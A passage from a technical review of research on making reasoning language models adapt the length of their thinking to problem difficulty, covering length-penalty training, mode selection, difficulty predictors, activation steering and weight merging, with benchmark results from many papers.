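Every MATH-500 problem has an assigned difficulty level, so the problems don't need to be sorted by each model's own results. Shim and colleagues report lengths by level for several models trained from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the average length at Level 5, the hardest, divided by the average at Level 1.

| Model | Tokens at Level 1 | Tokens at Level 5 | Accuracy at Level 5 | Ratio |
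|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,199 | 6,830 | 71.0% | 5.7 |
| ThinkPrune | 770 | 3,068 | 66.6% | 4.0 |
| LASER-DE | 898 | 4,056 | 69.6% | 4.5 |
| AdaptThink | 512 | 2,525 | 65.2% | 4.9 |
| LC-R1 | 626 | 3,880 | 59.3% | 6.2 |
| When2Think | 619 | 4,554 | 70.7% | 7.4 |

Length training does not reliably make a model more adaptive, since three of the five trained models have a lower ratio than the original. ThinkPrune came out above DeepScaleR in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, but here its ratio is well below that of its own original model. The two papers used slightly different versions of ThinkPrune.

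A higher ratio is also not always an improvement. LC-R1 has a higher ratio than the original model, writing six times as much on the hardest problems as on the easiest, but it lost 11.7 points of accuracy at Level 5. It evidently wrote too little on the hardest problems to solve them as often as before.

### Proportional and uneven cuts

Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *TRiMS* that a model can become far more efficient without raising the ratio of its response length on hard problems to that on easy ones. They trained DeepSeek's distilled models with a cap of 2,048 tokens on problems where at least one of 16 responses was correct and shorter than that, and 4,096 tokens on the others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 became 78% shorter at Levels 2 and 3 and 84% shorter at Level 5. The cut at Level 5 was the largest at any level, so the ratio between Level 5 and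 Level 1 cannot have risen.

The same holds across test sets. The smaller model's average length fell from 12,303 tokens to 2,197 on AIME 2024 and from 4,619 to 836 on MATH-500, so its AIME responses stayed about 2.6 times as long as its MATH-500 responses. Its accuracy rose slightly on both. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.1. Its accuracy on AIME fell from 51.7% to 49.6%, a small drop given that its responses there became 86% shorter.

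Bian and colleagues call this result difficulty-adaptive because training saves more tokens on harder problems, from about 1,900 at Level 1 to 6,200 at Level 5. That would also happen if training shortened every response by the same percentage. The two-level cap allows longer responses to hard problems during training, but even its higher limit is far below the original model's usual length on them.

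Training without a length penalty can also shorten reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains several unrelated ones. Even adding "1+1=?" after a problem shortened the reasoning on that problem by 43% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model and by 49% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Harder additional questions had about the same effect, so the models were not saving effort for a demanding second task.

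Deng and colleagues collected the shortest correct traces written in this way and trained each model to imitate them when given one question at a time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's responses became 60% shorter on MATH-500 and 34% shorter on AIME 2025, so its AIME responses went from 3.2 to 5.4 times as long as its MATH-500 responses. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and fell by 2.4 on AIME. Within MATH-500, the cuts were also larger at the easier levels.

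Their measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model suggest that such unevenness could come from a habit of stopping soon after finding the answer, even if the model never estimates how hard a problem is. In the model's original traces, the first correct answer came after 1,681 of 3,001 thinking tokens on MATH-500 and after 7,791 of 8,562 on AIME 2025, so the text after it made up 44% of the thinking on MATH-500 but only 9% on AIME. Removing all of that text would raise the ratio of AIME to MATH-500 thinking length from 2.9 to 4.6, which is more than the rise to 4.3 seen in the trained model.

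Adding a difficulty term to an already effective method seems to shorten responses modestly further. NVIDIA's DLER paper tests a version that tightens the length cap during training on problems the model already solves reliably, which made responses another 11% to 15% shorter than the plain cap did.

Some training leaves almost no variation in the length of a model's reasoning traces. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) asked models that can read images to work out which way a street photograph faces by comparing it with a map, and ranked the questions by how long people took to answer them. Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on worked solutions from a Gemini model and then by reinforcement learning. It became more accurate, but its traces were short and nearly the same length at every difficulty.

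This result is little evidence about length penalties, because Shin and colleagues do not describe using one. The model also showed no consistent relation between length and difficulty before training, so training had little adaptation to remove. But the result shows that accuracy can improve without the model learning to spend more tokens on questions that people find harder.

### Learning whether to think

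A better test of judgement is whether the way the model allocates tokens improves accuracy at a given average length. Kassenaar and colleagues came close to running this test when they trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long" and then reason accordingly.

A correct response earns a reward of up to 1.3 after "NoThink", up to 1.2 after "Short" and exactly 1 after "Long". The first two rewards shrink as the response grows, and the NoThink reward shrinks faster. "NoThink" gives the highest reward for correct responses of up to about 800 tokens, "Short" from there to about 3,000, and "Long" beyond that. During training, a NoThink response over 1,024 tokens or a Short one over 3,000 counts as wrong. Without these caps, the model could write "Short" and then reason at length. Another training term discourages the model from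 always choosing the same word, and the researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The trained model mostly chose "NoThink" on the easiest level of MATH-500 and "Long" on the hardest, though it never saw the difficulty labels. Over three training runs, its responses averaged 2,811 tokens and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 4,796 tokens and 79.6% for the original model.

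Kassenaar and colleagues also trained three versions of the model that each used only one mode, and plotted their accuracy against their length. Sending questions at random to two of these versions would give results on the straight line between them. Matching the three-mode model's accuracy on MATH-500 in this way would take 27% more tokens. On GSM8K, the three-mode model used 44% fewer tokens than the line. Its choice of mode must therefore carry information about which problems need longer reasoning.

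On AIME the model chose "Long" almost every time and did no better than the line. An earlier attempt on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target, failed because the model settled on a single mode within 50 steps under every setting the researchers tried. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and longer reasoning did not solve the remaining puzzles. Training can teach a model to adjust how long it thinks only if extra thinking changes the outcome on some problems and not on others.

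Shim and colleagues let the model choose between thinking and answering directly, and also reward shorter thinking. With When2Think, a correct response earns a bonus of

0.05 · exp(−α · length / usual length)

where α is 0.9 times the share of attempts in which a reference model solves the problem, and the usual length is that model's average on it. A correct answer without thinking earns the full 0.05. On a problem that the reference model always solves, halving the usual length adds about 0.012 to the bonus. If it solves the problem one time in ten, halving the length adds only 0.002. Shim and colleagues standardize rewards across different problems instead of within each problem's group, so this difference does not cancel out.

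The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model thought before giving about 20% of its responses to Level 1 problems, more than 70% of those to Level 5 problems and all of those to AIME problems. Its responses became 48% shorter at Level 1 and 33% shorter at Level 5, and its accuracy at Level 5 almost didn't change. On AIME 2024, it used 28% fewer tokens, and the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%.

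The gain on AIME may come mostly from the extra training itself rather than the difficulty-based reward. DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from the same starting model on the same problems without such a reward, and it solved 58% of the AIME problems in three attempts with even fewer tokens. When2Think's advantage is clearer on easy problems. At Level 1, its responses were half as long as DeepScaleR's and slightly more accurate.

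The 7-billion-parameter version of When2Think is one of the few cases where training seems to have moved tokens toward hard problems. Its responses became 36% shorter at Level 1 but 8% longer on AIME 2024, where its three-attempt score rose from 60.0% to 68.7%. The increase in length is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests, but responses lengthened by a similar amount on AIME 2025. Most other methods shortened responses to hard problems as well as easy ones.

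A model can also learn to allocate tokens poorly. In Shim and colleagues' tests, a model trained with AdaptThink to skip thinking where it can did so on 48% of AIME 2024 responses. Its three-attempt score on AIME 2024 was 44.7%, a little below the original model's 46.0%, and its accuracy at Level 5 of MATH-500 fell by 5.8 points.

### Predicting difficulty without training the model

A model without length-penalty training can also adapt the length of its reasoning if something else predicts the difficulty. Predictive Scheduling predicts difficulty before the reasoning starts and divides a fixed total of tokens among the questions accordingly. DiffAdapt uses a small classifier to sort questions into easy, normal and hard, and applies different generation settings to each group.

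*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the estimate as the trace grows. The researchers recorded a model's activations at every paragraph break in its traces on 600 MATH problems, and fitted a linear formula to predict from them how much thinking remains. On new problems, DyCon makes words such as "wait" less likely when the formula predicts that little thinking is left, and interferes less when it predicts that a lot is left.

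The difficulty estimate seems to matter. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, DyCon cut tokens on AIME 2024 by 16%, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.3%. Discouraging the same words by a fixed amount cut tokens by 41%, but accuracy fell to 33.3%. Because the fixed version cut far more tokens, part of its accuracy loss may come from shorter traces rather than from ignoring difficulty. Testing a weaker fixed setting that also cut 16% would have separated the two explanations.

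Tu and colleagues compare DyCon mainly with other methods that need no training. Their results can still be roughly compared with those of Deng and colleagues, because both groups used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and the original model's average lengths in the two papers are within 6% of each other.

| Problems | Tokens with DyCon | Tokens after ConPress training | Accuracy with DyCon | Accuracy after ConPress training |
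|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,494 → 1,098 (−27%) | 1,509 → 729 (−52%) | 95.9% → 95.7% | 95.1% → 95.0% |
| MATH-500 | 6,749 → 6,092 (−10%) | 6,634 → 2,661 (−60%) | 96.2% → 96.2% | 95.6% → 96.0% |
| AMC | 11,073 → 9,162 (−17%) | 10,772 → 4,482 (−58%) | 100% → 100% | 99.1% → 98.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 22,708 → 21,100 (−7%) | 21,442 → 14,258 (−34%) | 76.7% → 76.7% | 72.5% → 70.1% |

DyCon saves the largest share of tokens on the easiest set and the smallest on the hardest, so it makes the original model more adaptive without changing its weights. Training saved a share two to six times as large but slightly reduced accuracy on AIME. DyCon can only make a model reconsider less often, while training can also shorten the work that leads to the answer.

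ConPress is imitation training, so the table does not show how a length penalty would compare. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues also tested two models trained by reinforcement learning. LC-R1 cut tokens by 56% on GSM8K and 31% on AIME 2025, and AdaptThink cut them by 62% and 11%. DyCon cut them by 28% and 19% on the same original model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2 to 4 points for both trained models and did not change with DyCon. The two papers' baselines differ more for this model, so small differences between these figures mean little.

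Other ways of shortening an untrained model's responses lower accuracy much more. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues found that skipping the thinking lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 91.6% to 79.4%, and packing two test questions into each prompt lowered it to 66.2%. After training on traces from packed prompts, the model scored 92.4% and used fewer tokens than the untrained model did on packed prompts. Part of the benefit of training must come from keeping only the correct traces.

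A decisive test would compare three versions of one model: one trained with a length penalty, the original with a difficulty predictor, and the original with the same average cut applied to every problem. If the original with the predictor matched the trained model at equal length, training would only have put existing information to use.

### Released models

Developers of commercial models now describe adaptive thinking as a feature. Google's "dynamic thinking", introduced with Gemini 2.5 in 2025, adjusts the amount of thinking to the complexity of the request. Anthropic's "adaptive thinking", added to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, lets the model control when and how long it thinks, within an effort level that the user can set.

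When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in September 2025, it compared the two models on its employees' requests, ranked by the number of tokens the model generated. In the lowest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, and in the highest tenth it spent about twice as long. Because the requests were ranked by length rather than difficulty, the comparison shows that lengths became more spread out, but not that the extra tokens went to the requests that needed them.

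Outside measurements are rarer. Shin and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's traces were steadily longer for questions that people took longer to answer. Its accuracy still fell from 82% on the questions people answered fastest to 50% on those they answered slowest, so the extra thinking did not make up for the difficulty.

None of this can be attributed to a length penalty, because these companies have published too little about how they trained the models. The same behaviour could come from training on correctness alone, since DeepScaleR's lengths already varied with difficulty. It could also come from worked examples of different lengths, a learned choice between modes, or software that sets a thinking budget for each request. A new version usually also differs from the last in its data and underlying model, so comparing versions does not isolate any one cause.

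ServiceNow has disclosed more about Apriel-Reasoner, an open 15-billion-parameter model. It was trained with a length penalty that encourages shorter traces on easy problems and allows longer ones on hard problems. With a published recipe, other researchers can repeat the training without the difficulty term and measure how much the model still adapts trace length to difficulty.

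## Evidence from activations and weights

Shorter traces look much the same whether training made an existing style more common or taught a new one, so some researchers intervene inside the model instead. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. If adding one fixed list of numbers to these activations makes the original model reason briefly with little loss of accuracy, its weights must already contain most of what brief reasoning requires, because a single list is too small to encode new mathematical methods.

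### How steering works

The added list is called a steering vector. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, computed one from 50 questions. For each question they had a long trace from the reasoning model and a short one, mostly in formulas, from GPT-4o. The reasoning model read both, and they recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each:

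v = average of (activations after the short trace − activations after the long trace)

When the model works on a new problem, they add this vector at every token it writes, with γ setting the strength:

activations ← activations + γ · v

This shortened QwQ-32B's traces on MATH500 by 51% and raised its accuracy by 0.4 points. However, the 50 questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, and the short traces came from a different model.

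A single steering vector shifts activations by the same amount on every problem. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, instead train a small network to choose the shift from the current activations. In the best case, their method scored 6.0 points higher in accuracy than the next-best method with 14.5% fewer tokens. But the more such a network can learn, the less we can infer from its success about what the original model could already do.

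### A vector from a single trace

Vitenko (2026) ran more thorough controls in *VERS*. The method uses one helper model to describe activations in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activations. In one correct trace by Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each place, Vitenko changed the description to a prediction that the solution would simply continue, then converted both versions back into activations and took the difference. Vitenko averaged these differences to get a steering vector and added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

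| Problems | Original accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |

Random vectors of the same size did not shorten responses and usually lengthened them, so the vector's direction matters. The vector was as large as the activations themselves, although it contained little information.

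Simply telling the model to solve problems concisely also saved 34.9% of the tokens on GSM8K with no measurable loss of accuracy, and 23.9% on MATH-500 with a loss of 1.75 points. This supports the view that the model could already write short solutions, but it means steering adds little beyond this instruction on easy problems.

Steering seems to do more than make the model stop sooner. On 387 questions, Vitenko let the model think until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue normally. Continuing with steering cut the remaining thinking by 75% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, give or take about 3. The steered model apparently did most of the useful checking in far less text.

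Steering works much less well on hard problems. On MATH-500, it did not lower accuracy at Level 1 but lowered it by 8.2 points at Level 5. Adapted versions of the vector also lowered the accuracy of larger Qwen3 models on the competition problems by 3 to 6 points, while using 11% to 23% fewer tokens. DLER's training made the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME responses 76% shorter without lowering accuracy. The models differ, but a fixed vector does not seem able to reproduce what good training achieves on hard problems. The original model might still be able to achieve it with steering that varies from one step to the next.

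Vitenko also trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate traces. The copy trained on the model's own shortest correct traces used only 0.2% fewer tokens than the original. The copy trained on the shortest correct steered traces used 33% fewer without steering, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 points. Training can therefore build a steered style into the weights. The first copy's tiny reduction also suggests that Lorup's 34% reduction did not come only from picking the shortest of four responses. The reworked answers or the second round of training may have mattered more.

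### Comparing a model with its length-trained versions

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) examined the internals of several length-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. They estimated where in each trace the model's confidence in the answer levels off. In the original model, this happened at a median of about 1,650 tokens, in traces with a median length of about 3,700.

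They then trained versions with a uniform length penalty and with a separate token budget for each problem. Confidence still levelled off at about 1,650 tokens in every version. The uniform penalty cut the thinking after that point by 19%. The trained versions therefore reached their answers no sooner than the original and saved tokens only afterwards, mostly in the longest traces.

However, this training barely shortened the model's reasoning. The uniform penalty cut thinking tokens by 5.9% on AMC competition problems, whereas DLER's training shortened the same original model's responses to such problems by 66%. Jayabahu and Adeleke argue that one reward for a trace of thousands of tokens cannot teach a model where to stop. DLER's results suggest that the problem lay in Jayabahu and Adeleke's training runs, not in length penalties generally. Measuring the same point in DLER's published models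 would be a much better test of whether strong length training makes a model reach its answers sooner.

Jayabahu and Adeleke's own method starts from a steering vector. To compute it, they subtracted the model's activations before it settled on the right answer from its activations afterward, and averaged the difference over 457 correct traces. Adding a modest amount of this vector throughout a trace shortened the thinking by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56% because the model didn't stop at the right time.

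To fix the timing, they trained the model's lower layers on 24 problems. The training target shifted the activations in the vector's direction, with the shift reaching full strength when a forced answer first became correct and staying there for the rest of the thinking. This cut thinking by 20% to 24% on MATH500, AMC and AIME and changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. The cuts were larger on problems where the original model kept thinking longer after it could give the right answer, with a correlation of 0.70. The original model probably already had information about when it had an answer, and the training linked that information to stopping, since 24 problems are unlikely to have taught the model to recognise this from scratch.

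Part of the saving came from fewer runaway reasoning traces. The share of AIME responses with unfinished reasoning at 16,000 tokens fell from 31–38% to 6–9%.

### Merging weights

If length training mainly adds a short style, it might be possible to add that style to the original weights without the accompanying loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which had lost almost 3 points on AIME 2024 after DLER training. They kept the largest 25% of the weight changes from training, multiplied them by 0.7, and added them to the original model.

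| Model | Average tokens | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,996 | 9,899 | 66.4% | 95.4% |
| After DLER training | 2,735 | 3,867 | 63.5% | 95.0% |
| Merged | 3,237 | 5,013 | 66.7% | 95.2% |

The merged model recovered the lost accuracy on AIME and half of the small loss on MATH. Its responses were on average 46% shorter than the original model's (47% in the paper's introduction). The evidence for the recovery is weak, because the 3-point gain on AIME amounts to about 15 of 480 responses.

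The merged model's AIME responses were also 30% longer than the trained model's, so some of the recovery may come from undoing part of the training. But Liu and colleagues report that averaging the two models or interpolating between them either recovered little accuracy or made responses much longer. Keeping only the largest changes worked better, which suggests that the changes that shorten responses are partly separate from those that harm accuracy. A merge that kept a random quarter of the changes would test whether their size matters.

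Even a clean separation would not show that the original model already had the short style. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning makes small changes concentrated in relatively few weights. Adding a fraction of a small change tends to produce a fraction of its effect, whether the change makes an existing behavior more common or adds a new skill.

Other researchers merge a reasoning model with the short-answer model it came from:

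merged weights = short-answer weights + λ · (reasoning weights − short-answer weights)

In *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged a reasoning model, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, with a short-answer model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Simple averaging lowered accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems from 47.3% to 37.5% and shortened responses by 34%. For their best merge, they chose a separate λ for each layer, which sets how much of the reasoning model to keep, from none at 0 to all at 1. They kept more of it where they estimated that a change would do the most damage. This merge scored 48.8% with responses 60% shorter, though on AIME it solved 26.7% of the problems instead of 30.0%.

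Much of the distilled model's reasoning can therefore be cut without losing accuracy, at least on easier problems. But this merge partly reverses the training that made the model reason at length, and the short style comes from the other model. The merge is evidence that a short and accurate model exists somewhere between the two. It doesn't show that a length penalty would find the same one.

A model that can write both long and short traces must also choose between them. *Ada-R1* (2025) merges a long-reasoning model with a short-reasoning one, then trains the merged model to prefer the style that suits each problem.

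### Reading difficulty from activations

If the original model contained a difficulty signal that training linked to length, it would be easy to explain how the trained model adjusts its reasoning length to a problem's difficulty. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, looked for such a signal using 500 competitive programming problems. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it, then used a linear formula, called a probe, to predict difficulty from the activations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The probe explained about 22% of the variation in difficulty, compared with about 4% for simple features such as question length.

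The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction throughout the thinking, by up to three standard deviations either way. If this signal controlled how long the model thinks, shifting it toward "easier" should have shortened the trace. Instead, the average length stayed within 5% of its usual value, between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens. Shifting the activations along random directions had similarly little effect.

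A probe can predict a problem's difficulty from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Suppose the decision to continue thinking depends on w · h, where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights in a later layer. Adding αd to h, where d is the probe's direction, changes w · h by α(w · d). If w · d is zero, this has no effect on the decision, however well d predicts difficulty. For example, the probe might detect the problem's topic, which is related to difficulty but which the model represents for other reasons.

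The experiment has two weaknesses. Before fitting the probe, Gjølbye and colleagues removed from both the activations and the difficulty scores whatever a linear formula could predict from trace length, which may have removed the signal that controls length. The reported lengths also exceed the paper's stated limit of 32,768 tokens. If most traces ran into some limit, a modest push might not have shown up in the average. The result therefore rules out a simple role for one difficulty direction in one model, but the model may still use difficulty in another form.

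Jayabahu and Adeleke report a similar case in *The Halt Vector*. A second direction, built from a guessing game, was at least as easy to read from the activations as their own, but pushing along it had almost no effect on length.

Even useful information in the activations can be hard to exploit. Vitenko trained a probe to predict whether the next paragraph would start a check that corrects a wrong answer. Given one paragraph break that preceded such a check and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher 84% of the time. But switching off the steering where the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random. Such checks made up only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt, so most of the probe's positive predictions were probably wrong. DyCon, which adjusts its intervention based on a prediction of how much thinking remains, had more success.

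Finding a difficulty signal in a length-trained model would not show that length training created it. On logic puzzles, Gjølbye and colleagues could predict difficulty better from ordinary chat models (36% to 50% of the variation) than from reasoning models (16% to 33%), so the signal does not depend on reasoning training. Showing that length training connected an existing signal to length would require shifting activations along the same direction in the original and trained models and finding that only the trained model's traces changed length. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test a length-trained model.

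### Training only a steering vector

A more direct way to test whether length-penalty training elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones would be to freeze the original weights, train only one steering vector per layer, and compare the result with an ordinary length-penalty run on accuracy at equal length. Both runs would use the same reward, problems and number of steps. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers with 3,584 activations each, training could adjust only about 100,000 numbers instead of 7 billion.

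If the vectors matched full training on hard problems as well as easy ones, elicitation would explain most of what the length penalty does. If they fell short, the gap might reflect new learning, or existing behaviour that a constant vector cannot trigger at the right moment. Making the vectors depend on the current activations, while still limiting how much they can learn, would help distinguish these two explanations.

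*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors for accuracy matched the performance of fully trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. It is unclear whether anyone has run the same experiment with a length penalty.

Qwen3.5-4B with a 4K training cap would be a good setting for testing steering vectors alone. Full training there beat the original model's forced answers by 26 points on AIME. If steering vectors closed most of that gap, the original weights would already have contained nearly everything needed for the shorter solutions.
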